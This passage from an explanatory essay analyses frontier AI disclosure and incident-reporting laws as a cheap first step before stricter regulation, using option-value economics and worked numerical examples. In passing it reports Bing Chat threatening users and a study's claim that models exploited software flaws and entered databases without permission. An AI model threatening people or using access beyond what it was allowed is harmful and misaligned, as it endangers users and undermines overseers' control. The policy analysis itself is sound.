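# Disclosure and incident-reporting laws for frontier AI as a cheap first step before stricter rules

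## What is the idea of requiring disclosure before stricter AI rules?

Frontier AI disclosure laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to publish safety documents and report serious incidents to a government body. The European Union's AI Act includes such requirements, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws. These laws mostly don't specify how safe a model has to be. Many of their defenders think governments should first find out what the models can do and how companies handle the dangers, then set binding safety standards if the evidence shows they are needed.

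Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very broad range of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use computing power as a stand-in. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and the law's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

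### Disclosure duties and substantive rules

A disclosure law can require developers to publish information or to report it confidentially to an agency. California's SB 53 does both. Large developers must post a frontier framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, on their websites. Frontier developers also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see these reports.

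A substantive rule governs what a developer does with its models. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, contained several such rules. One would have prohibited developers from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

The contrast between the two bills is sharpest on shutting models down. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. In its July 2025 analysis of a draft of SB 53, the committee proposed requiring developers only to disclose whether they could. A developer without that ability would have violated SB 1047 but could have met the proposed SB 53 requirement by disclosing the fact.

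SB 53 does more than require disclosure. A large developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. The state therefore enforces safety rules that the company itself writes. The company can change these rules as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The evidence dilemma

The usual reason for requiring disclosure before substantive rules is a problem that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and 95 other experts named the "evidence dilemma" in an international review of AI safety. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, and they may lock in the wrong measures. If it waits for better evidence, the harm may come first, or capabilities may jump so suddenly that nobody can prepare. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani,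 Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its reasoning on this dilemma.

California's SB 1047 shows the risk of acting early. The bill would have covered models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Within nine months of its veto, Bommasani and colleagues reported that much recent progress came from giving models more computing power while they work on an answer, and that the computing power needed to build a model of a given quality had fallen. A safety standard based on the size of the training run might well have started to miss the models it was meant to cover before the first inspection. SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, so it has the same weakness. The defence of SB 53 is that a reporting duty does less damage than a ban if it is aimed at the wrong models.

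Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to illustrate the danger of acting late. Researchers were describing its security problems by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines in a day. Policymakers dealt with the incident but did not address the network's design, and by the time the network had become commercial, its flaws had become hard to fix.

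*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that waiting alone will not ease the dilemma, because governments tend to invest too little in gathering evidence. It therefore treats a shortage of evidence as a reason to impose documentation and reporting duties now: "our first regulatory goal must be producing evidence."

Companies can also keep evidence to themselves. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco manufacturers, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public statements stressed uncertainty, and ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming accurately while the company called such projections speculative. They are careful not to ascribe the same motives to AI companies. But a developer knows more about its models than anyone outside, and a government that only waits for evidence will learn only what the developer chooses to tell it. Developers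 disclosed little in 2024, when an index of 14 major ones gave them average scores of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about the effects of their models in use.

### Disclosure as an option

An option is the ability to take a step later without an obligation to take it. Someone who likes a house but worries about the foundations may pay a surveyor before deciding. The fee is small next to the price of the house, and the buyer can walk away if the report is bad. On the staged view of AI regulation, disclosure duties are like the fee and substantive rules are like the purchase. The government requires disclosure first and adopts substantive rules, which is called exercising the option, only if the evidence calls for them. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the extra value of keeping a choice open when information will arrive before the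 choice has to be made.

The comparison with a fee that holds a house is imperfect. California can pass a safety standard in any session, with or without a disclosure law. The first stage gives the state knowledge and some practical groundwork, such as an agency that has handled reports and a legal definition of who must file them. It also doesn't pause AI development the way the fee holds the house. Models keep improving while the state studies them, and a rule that would have been easy to apply in one year may be harder to apply three years later.

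Still, what defenders have written fits the view that disclosure keeps open the option of stricter rules later. Bommasani and colleagues call incident reporting a starting point for regulation that need not subject companies to further requirements, and a "critical first step" toward weighing the costs and benefits of regulating. They add that knowing how developers handle safety helps show whether further intervention is necessary.

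Some AI researchers reason similarly. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits on AI development, often without being asked about it directly. One wanted mandatory reporting so that people could make informed decisions "as things develop". Another expected any threshold set early to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Five is a small number, but these participants work on the technology, and their worry is the first half of the evidence dilemma.

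### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The idea of proceeding in steps is older than the California law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) outlined a sequence in which regulators would first help companies disclose information voluntarily, then require disclosure, and also audit companies against established safety frameworks. Some proposals at the time were more ambitious. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, and finds signs of a newer, more modest consensus around published safety frameworks.

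California turned to disclosure after a stricter bill failed. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in the 2024 session, would have required safety protocols before training began, independent audits and a new state board to oversee the rules. A developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence.

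Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. But he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". His stated objection was to the evidence behind this bill, and he left room for binding rules of some kind. In his reply, Wiener rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

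Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group, which published the California Report on 17 June 2025. The report didn't endorse any bill. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would describe their own safety practices, since they know the technology best, and outside evaluators and whistleblowers would provide a check on those descriptions.

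Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines. Until then, the bill had been about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the new duties as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

Legislators narrowed the bill over the summer. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, by September they had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, restricted several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and moved assessments of models used internally from public disclosures to confidential filings. These changes reduced the burden on companies, but also the evidence the law could generate, and the audits had been the bill's plainest means of verification. In *California Just Passed the First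 U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) welcomed the statute as a model for "evidence-generating transparency measures" but also complained that its high bar for reporting incidents might hamper governments in dealing with future harms.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto. In the announcement by the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's three leaders said the law moved the state toward the principles in their report.

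### Evidence as a stated purpose

The case for gathering evidence appears to have been part of the reasoning before the bill was weakened, rather than a justification added afterwards. Months before the final cuts, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "multiple forms of evidence-generating policy" because the existing evidence on the gravest risks was inconclusive. In the findings that open SB 53, legislators similarly declared that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent, that mandatory, standardised reports were necessary to give the government and the public timely and accurate information, and that incident reports would let the state monitor and respond to dangerous capabilities as they emerge.

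Only one of the law's findings concerns further legislation, and it is about smaller developers, whose models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The law also requires yearly reviews. According to the governor's office, one of these requires the Department of Technology to recommend "appropriate updates to the law", but the statute requires only advice on three definitions, which determine the models and companies the law covers. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the Legislature an anonymised yearly summary of incidents. The text therefore supports the claim that California wanted evidence more strongly than the claim that it planned a second stage.

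The clearest statement of a staged plan is outside the statute, in *Trust but Verify*, a study by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November 2026. They write that SB 53 is supposed to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence "to inform future policies", and they call it a critical first step that should not be the last. They also argue that the need has grown, since models have now exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both this study and the California Report, and Cuéllar worked on both, so the study is good evidence of what the architects intended, though the legislators who voted for the bill may have had other reasons.

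Not everyone agrees that disclosure should come first. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a federal law that would let agencies set and enforce safety standards for companies. The group prefers the version of New York's RAISE Act passed by the state legislature in 2025, which barred companies from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and so offered some recourse against companies that fail to protect the public.

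### Four claims behind the staged approach

Whether disclosure is a sensible first step depends on four claims, and one false claim can make it a poor first step even if the other three are true. For example, even a very cheap disclosure requirement isn't worth its cost if nobody acts on the information.

1. The duties are cheap. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, so that sharing it costs little more. Anthropic, a frontier developer that supported SB 53, told legislators that the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. That is a point in favour of low cost, though it also raises the question of how much new information the bill would bring in.

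2. The duties are reversible. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement that proves pointless. But Bommasani and colleagues themselves warn that early choices in governance tend to persist, and Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions about implementation to shape its handling of AI risk for years.

3. The duties yield information that the government and the public would otherwise have lacked. This depends on what counts as a reportable incident, on how much detail a framework has to contain, and on whether anyone can check what a company has written.

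4. Governments use the information. Bommasani and colleagues take seriously the charge of "transparency washing", in which disclosure goes on without any substantive change. Their remedy is a concrete plan, made in advance, for analysing what companies disclose and basing later decisions on it.

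## When is a disclosure duty worth more than waiting or regulating now?

Governments have to decide how to handle frontier AI under uncertainty, with some prospect of learning more. Whether they should wait, regulate or require disclosure depends largely on where the information comes from and how much harm occurs before it arrives. In the 1970s economists began to study irreversible decisions, mostly about land, that would be easier to make later, with better information. For example, nobody can bring back an old forest once a builder clears it, and nobody knows at the time what it might have been worth.

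### How quasi-option value works

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value to correct a common mistake in cost-benefit analysis, which was to replace each uncertain quantity with its average and then pick the project with the higher total. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied the choice between keeping public forests around Paris and clearing them for a ring road. It proved that planners who work with averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

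The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains why with the example of a forest that a government can keep or clear for farming. Keeping the forest for good is worth 320 if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, a planner who spares the forest for now but must decide its later use today would keep it for good, for an average value of 190. A planner who can decide after learning whether the forest is valuable would keep it if it is and clear it if it isn't, for an average of 230. The difference, 40, is the quasi-option value.

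Let K be the uncertain value of keeping the forest and C the value of clearing it later. A planner who learns these values before choosing gets E[max(K, C)], the average value of the better choice in each case, while one who doesn't gets max(E[K], E[C]), the higher of the two averages. The first amount is never lower than the second, so quasi-option value, the difference between them, is never negative. Clearing the forest at once has no quasi-option value, because the planner can't use the information after the trees are gone.

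Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, illustrate option value with rough figures, some of them hypothetical. A wild relative of corn grows in the Mexican mountains. It comes back every year without replanting, and breeders might use it to make corn cheaper to grow. They put the expected future benefits of developing the land at $3.1 billion and those of preserving it at $0.76 billion, yet the option value was still $328 million. A planner should therefore develop the land only if the immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop it for any immediate gain.

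Irreversible steps can still be justified. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility reduces a project's benefits, and that the planner should then weigh benefits against costs as usual. That reduction can also be small next to other uncertainties. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Something similar is probably true of AI, where people disagree far more about the size of the danger than about the value of flexibility.

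Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes option value from the closely related value of information. For a planner deciding whether to clear a forest, option value assumes that the land has been left alone. The value of information is how much better the planner does with the information than without it, taking the best first step in each case. If clearing the forest today is the best choice either way, the information is worth nothing, even though the option value is positive. The value of information is the more useful measure for disclosure laws, because legislators need to know whether a particular duty would improve their decisions.

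### Two things that are hard to undo

Quasi-option value favours whichever choice leaves more options open, and people disagree about which choice that is in AI policy. One reason to delay a strict rule is that it may be hard to undo. Companies can't recover what they have spent on complying, and Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that regulatory regimes tend to persist longer than people expect. But AI development may also be hard to undo, which is a reason to restrain the companies. Nobody can reliably recall a model once others have copied it, or repair every harm it has done.

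According to the OECD chapter, climate policy involves the same conflict. Some people want to postpone emissions cuts because climate science is improving quickly and money spent on the wrong measures can't be recovered. But the planet keeps warming during the delay, and much of the damage is also permanent. A sound analysis has to include both kinds of loss.

A disclosure duty leaves open the choice of regulating later but does little about harm in the meantime, so any comparison with a strict rule has to include that harm.

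### Passive and active learning

Arrow and Fisher assumed passive learning, in which information about the land arrives with time, whatever the planner does. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, separately considered a planner who can learn only by developing some of the land. The planner then learns nothing by waiting, and the case for some development becomes stronger.

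Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, accept the point but doubt that it applies often. It does apply to oil off the coast of California, because nobody can be sure that the seabed holds enough oil to sell until somebody drills an exploratory well. Even there, if any development at all would reveal everything, as Freeman's model assumed, one well would be enough and there would be no need to develop the whole field first. The point does not apply to a wild plant's medical value, because biologists can study the plant without clearing its habitat, though somebody has to pay for the study. Arrow and Fisher's result therefore still holds, provided the information is worth its cost.

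Like the biologists' study, a disclosure duty is a form of active learning, because the government gets the information only if it acts, and it doesn't require the government to take an irreversible step. But AI models change more while they are being studied than a forest does during a survey. Safety frameworks and test results can warn of a danger before a model's release. Incident reports are closer to exploratory wells, because they exist only after something has happened.

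### What a signal is worth

The value of a signal is the expected loss of the best choice without it, minus the expected loss when one chooses after seeing it. An expected loss is the average over all possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. If a is the action and L(a) the loss that follows, the value is

min over a of E[L(a)] − E[min over a of E[L(a) | signal]].

An invented example shows how this works for a disclosure duty. The figures are in arbitrary units and are not estimates.

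Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that AI is dangerous. If it is, and nobody regulates it, it causes 20 units of harm before a later rule could take effect and 80 afterwards. A strict rule costs 40 and prevents all harm after it takes effect. A government that adopts the rule now loses 40 and can't recover it if AI turns out to be safe. A government that never regulates loses 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. With no further information, a government should therefore not regulate.

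Suppose the government can also impose a disclosure duty that costs 1. The duty produces an alarm 80 percent of the time if AI is dangerous and a false alarm 10 percent of the time if AI is safe. The government adopts the rule after an alarm and does nothing otherwise.

| Case | Probability | Loss | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, with an alarm | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 14.4 |
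| Dangerous, with no alarm | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 100 | 6.0 |
| Safe, with a false alarm | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 40 | 2.8 |
| Safe, with no alarm | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

The shares add up to 23.2, and the duty itself adds 1, for a total of 24.2. The best choice without the signal loses 30, so the signal is worth 30 − 23.2 = 6.8, and the government's net gain from the duty is 30 − 24.2 = 5.8.

The government is right to act on an alarm. Alarms occur with probability 0.24 + 0.07 = 0.31, and AI is dangerous in 0.24 / 0.31, or 77 percent, of those cases. The expected later harm is then 0.77 × 80, or about 62, which is more than the rule costs. If there is no alarm, the chance of danger falls to about 9 percent and the expected later harm to about 7, which is less than the rule costs.

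The best choice depends on p, the probability that AI is dangerous. The expected loss is 5 + 64p with a disclosure duty, 100p if the government never regulates, and 40 if it regulates now. The duty therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 14 and 55 percent. Someone who puts p below that range should oppose even a disclosure duty, and someone who puts it above should want regulation now.

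The value of a disclosure duty depends heavily on the quality of its signal. Suppose legislators set a narrow reporting threshold, so that the duty detects only 20 percent of dangerous cases but never gives a false alarm. The expected loss rises to 28.6, and the duty's gain over doing nothing falls from 5.8 to 1.4. California legislators moved in this direction when they limited several kinds of reportable incident in SB 53 to those that cause actual harm. Under a narrow duty, the absence of reports also gives officials little reassurance, because it lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 30 to about 26 percent.

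### Whether anyone acts on the alarm

So far the government has always adopted the rule after an alarm. Let q be the chance that it does. If it ignores the alarm, it loses the same 30 as if it had never regulated, plus the cost of the duty. The expected loss is

1 + 23.2q + 30(1 − q) = 31 − 6.8q.

This is below 30 if q exceeds 1 / 6.8, or about 15 percent, so a cheap duty with a good signal can be worthwhile even if legislators ignore most alarms. With the narrow reporting threshold, the required q rises to about 42 percent.

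The result changes sharply if people already put the probability that AI is dangerous at 0.5. Never regulating then has an expected loss of 50, so regulating now, at 40, is the better alternative to the duty. The expected loss with the duty is 51 − 14q, which is below 40 only if q exceeds about 79 percent. Two people could agree about the cost and accuracy of a disclosure law and still disagree about whether to pass it, because one would otherwise do nothing and the other would otherwise regulate. As their estimate of the danger rises, the person who would otherwise regulate at once needs more certainty that the second stage will follow, while the person who would otherwise do nothing needs less.

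*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a similar choice for firms, which can adopt AI at once, wait, or run a limited trial before deciding. It cites Adner and Levinthal's earlier warning that a series of decisions isn't automatically an option. There has to be a credible right to act later, a limit to the possible loss and a real decision at the end. In the model, a trial is worth running only because it changes what the firm can do at that final decision. A disclosure duty is the government's version of a trial, so at q = 0 it creates paperwork and no benefit.

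### Harm that comes before the rule

Even a good signal can be useless if it comes too late. Suppose the probability of danger is again 0.3, but 60 of the 100 units of harm occur before a later rule can apply. An alarm still raises the chance of danger to 77 percent, but only 40 units of harm remain. The rule would prevent about 31 units on average and cost 40, so the government should not impose it even after an alarm. The disclosure duty then costs 1 without changing the decision, and the government would do better without it. In this example, the duty stops being worthwhile once about 44 of the 100 units occur before the rule can apply.

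The danger is no smaller in this version, and someone who puts its probability at 0.5 should regulate at once. But disclosure is no longer a useful middle course between waiting and regulating. A government can make it useful again by shortening the delay between an alarm and a working rule, or by getting the alarm sooner. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes rules that apply before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. It finds particular promise in the second kind, which let a regulator examine a finished system before the public uses it. The paper doesn't model learning, but its distinction matters for disclosure too, because a test result that arrives before a model's release lets a regulator prevent more harm than an incident report that arrives afterwards.

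Research in climate economics reaches a similar conclusion. Using a simplified climate model, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly. If learning is slow and there is a risk of crossing a tipping point soon, early action is worth paying extra for. The choice for AI likewise depends on whether evidence accumulates faster than harm.

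### Waiting for events

Opponents of new AI laws often assume that the evidence will arrive without them. Rinehart (2025) makes this case in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that regulators already hold a real option, the finance term for an option to invest, because they can act now or wait until they know where the problems are. A new rule should therefore be good enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

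Rinehart's best point is that waiting doesn't leave AI ungoverned. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and he also points to consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. If these tools reveal dangers, the government learns passively. Suppose in the example that, after the first 20 units of harm, events reveal for certain and at no cost whether AI is dangerous. The government then adopts the rule only if AI is dangerous, and its expected loss is 0.3 × (20 + 40) = 18, which is lower than 24.2. In that case, a disclosure duty would only add its own cost.

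Much therefore depends on how soon events reveal the danger. If they do so only after 50 units of harm, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (50 + 40) = 27. A government with the original disclosure duty, which can act on an alarm after 20 units and still learn from events if the alarm fails, has an expected loss of 23.6. The duty is useful again because it speeds up learning that would have come anyway. Rinehart doesn't estimate how much harm would occur during the wait, but the finance theory he draws on requires that figure. Traeger's *What's the Option?* explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning once one has chosen to preserve, whereas the option value used in finance is the net value of preserving. Waiting has a positive net value only if the learning is worth more than whatever is lost in the meantime.

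Rinehart's view of existential risks is also compatible with disclosure laws. He writes that for these risks "detection is more important than prevention", and a duty to report dangerous behaviour is a means of detection. He was writing about AI legislation in general in February 2025, five months before SB 53 became a disclosure bill, and his argument is much stronger against strict rules than against reporting. He also concedes that a regulator's option to act later creates uncertainty for companies, which often want clear rules even when the rules are costly. Companies under a disclosure law face the same uncertainty about what will come next.

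The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, makes a similar argument for "strategic forbearance" in comments to the White House science office. It wants agencies to rely on existing law and gather evidence before they write detailed mandates, and it offers commercial spaceflight as a model. A 2004 law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety regulations for the industry until 2023, unless a serious incident occurred. This is a good precedent for delaying strict rules but not for doing without new duties, because the same law made companies tell passengers about the risks in writing and disclose their vehicles' safety records. The agency could also still license launches and investigate accidents.

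### Gathering information early

Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that governments should avoid strict rules for now, but they don't expect the necessary information to emerge on its own. Their argument has four premises. AI could transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to handle them. A technology with serious military uses will need some government oversight. Governments need years to build the institutions that could provide that oversight.

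The last premise matters most. An agency that starts collecting information now can learn to protect it, interpret it and share it with the right people. If it starts in a crisis, it will make worse decisions, and clumsy rules may hurt companies as well as the public. Suppose early experience reduces the cost of a later rule in the example from 40 to 30. The expected loss with the duty then drops from 24.2 to 21.1, and the chance of action needed to make the duty worthwhile falls from about 15 to 10 percent. A duty can thus help the government decide whether to act and make it better at acting.

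Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit on this kind of preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of helping society through such a transition would justify the money. This reasoning alone would support nearly any measure that might help, including strict rules. They avoid that conclusion by treating lost innovation as the only drawback that matters and holding that disclosure causes almost none. Their case therefore depends on the duties being as light as they say.

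A libertarian might object that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that they can't promise otherwise, but reply that reporting duties and skilled staff are not powers to command anyone, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. This is reasonable, but preparation that doesn't push a government toward strict rules also doesn't guarantee that it will act on a warning. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs, but most of their proposals are about gathering information and building expertise.

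They also think that American state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports, and that the reports would be of limited use to a single state. They would leave publication requirements to the states for now and have the federal government collect the reports. If they are right, a warning sent to a state emergency office is less valuable than the same warning sent to a well-staffed national agency.

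Bullock (2026) accepts that someone who is confident that the safety gained from strict rules would outweigh the innovation lost can reasonably say the strategy doesn't go far enough. This fits the example, where regulating at once is the best option if danger is likely enough.

### Demanding evidence first

A government can also prevent learning by demanding too much evidence before acting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation, such as documentation and reporting duties. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific knowledge can justify postponing a ban, but not postponing a label requirement.

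They give several reasons to think the evidence governments receive without new duties is skewed as well as scarce. One is that companies disclose selectively. In 2023 users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes turned aggressive and even threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes that other researchers could have learned from. Another reason is that past success is a poor guide to rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record.

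Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, since an engineer's email about a possible defect could later help someone who sues. Without a duty to document dangers, a cautious company has a reason not to write them down. This is the strongest argument against relying on future events for evidence, because some of the most useful facts are inside the companies and, if nobody records them, may be lost by the time an investigator asks.

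Researchers who call for evidence-based AI policy also have a fair point. They mostly want strong evidence before "highly committal" measures, and a reporting duty commits a government to little. A government can therefore set a high standard of evidence for strict rules and a low one for disclosure. The duty fails to inform the decision on strict rules, though, if no report could meet the standard for adopting them. In the original example, the rule costs 40 units and would prevent 80 units of harm if the danger is real, so the government should adopt it when the chance of danger exceeds 50 percent. An alarm raises that chance to 77 percent. If legislators insist on 90 percent, no alarm will persuade them to adopt the rule, and the duty is wasted even if companies comply honestly.

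Casper and colleagues also answer the objection that disclosure is a slippery slope to stricter regulation. If strict rules follow, they argue, it will be because the information persuaded legislators, and a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. This is a persuasive defence of disclosure in general, but it doesn't show that every disclosure duty is worth having. In the example, a duty with no false alarms has to detect more than about 8 percent of dangerous cases to justify even its cost of 1. The 15 measures Casper and colleagues list, from registering models to independent risk assessments, differ widely in what they cost and what they would reveal.

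### Acting before the evidence

Advocates of precaution expect harm that arrives early, is very large or can't be repaired. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a principle for such cases, under which society pays a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while it gathers information. This is Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, applied to a new technology instead of a builder. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, apply both ideas to AI. They think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be nearly existential, but they also want governments to treat AI regulation as an investment they can delay, expand, revise or abandon as evidence comes in.

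The case for regulating early is strong when the potential harm is very large, because small failures of detection or political will then cause large losses. If the probability of danger stays at 0.3 but the later harm rises from 80 to 300, never regulating loses 96 on average, while regulating now still loses 40. Disclosure first loses slightly less, 37.4, if the government acts on every alarm. About half of that loss comes from dangerous cases that the duty fails to detect. If the government acts on fewer than about 96 percent of alarms, regulating at the start would have been better.

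Winter and Bullock reply that a rule made too early may not work. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to regulate home taping shortly before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. The numerical example so far has assumed that a strict rule prevents all later harm. Suppose instead that a rule adopted now, in ignorance, prevents only half of it. If the probability of danger is 0.5 and the total harm is 100, regulating now loses 40 + 25 = 65, which is worse than the loss of 50 from never regulating. Winter and Bullock also argue that companies in authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped, and that advanced AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic.

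These objections weaken the case for a general ban more than the case for a limited rule against a danger people already understand. The historical record is also more mixed than Winter and Bullock suggest. They praise the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet, but the California Report cites the internet's security flaws as a warning. Both readings can be right, since a government might sensibly have left online business alone while requiring better security.

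### Formal models of learning and regulation

Economists have recently built several models of how to regulate a technology while people are still learning about it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) groups the earlier models by how society learns. It learns by waiting in a 2024 model by Acemoglu and Lensman, and by using the technology in work by Guerreiro and colleagues and by Gans. Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model allows for both.

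In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, and it can't scale back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It may care less than society about the harm, or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period that the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information.

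The cap prevents a firm from going faster. If a firm chooses to go slower than the cap allows, it does so because it sees enough value in waiting for possible bad news, and society benefits at least as much from the wait because it has more to fear from bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, then among policies with such a guarantee, this is the only one the regulator will have no reason to replace later. This matters for any staged plan, because a promise to act on future evidence is worth little if the government will want to break it.

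The model contains no disclosure duty, but one could inform the cap, which depends on what the regulator knows. Better information can only improve the guarantee. The model also counts against requiring disclosure alone in the first stage. Its cap applies from the first period, while everyone is still learning, because growth in the meantime is irreversible. How tight the cap should be depends on what the regulator believes at the start, and a very optimistic regulator might hardly restrain the firm at all.

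Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a different unknown, which is how much a month of safety research reduces risk. A company divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. The regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly risk of catastrophe stays within a ceiling, and that no stage of development arrives more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't overtake. In the numerical example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if the company did no safety research, so the company would have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving took 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, this would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both guarantees.

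Gan's figures also suggest what better evidence might be worth. Under one policy Gan studies, the company works only on safety at first, then repeats its normal development path with the larger computing supply it has by then. At the lowest research productivity for which a version of this policy keeps both promises, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as the main scenario assumes, the smallest loss to customers under this policy would be only 4.1 percent. These inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way.

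Gan's risk ceiling would be a strict substantive rule, and to enforce it a regulator would need outside assessors to estimate how dangerous each model is. The assessors would need much of the information that disclosure duties are meant to supply, so a government that regulated now would still have to build much of the disclosure system.

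## What must AI developers disclose under the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU?

Disclosure laws can help governments make better decisions only if companies must report the right facts soon enough. California, New York, Illinois and the EU now have laws that set out what frontier developers must report. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect partly in 2027 and partly in 2028. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce their duties since August 2026.

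The three state laws share most of their wording. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it is closer to the California law than the earlier version was. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, describes it as largely modelled on the other two. Unlike the state laws, the European law requires companies to reduce the risks from their models, and the reports help the Commission check that they do.

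| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
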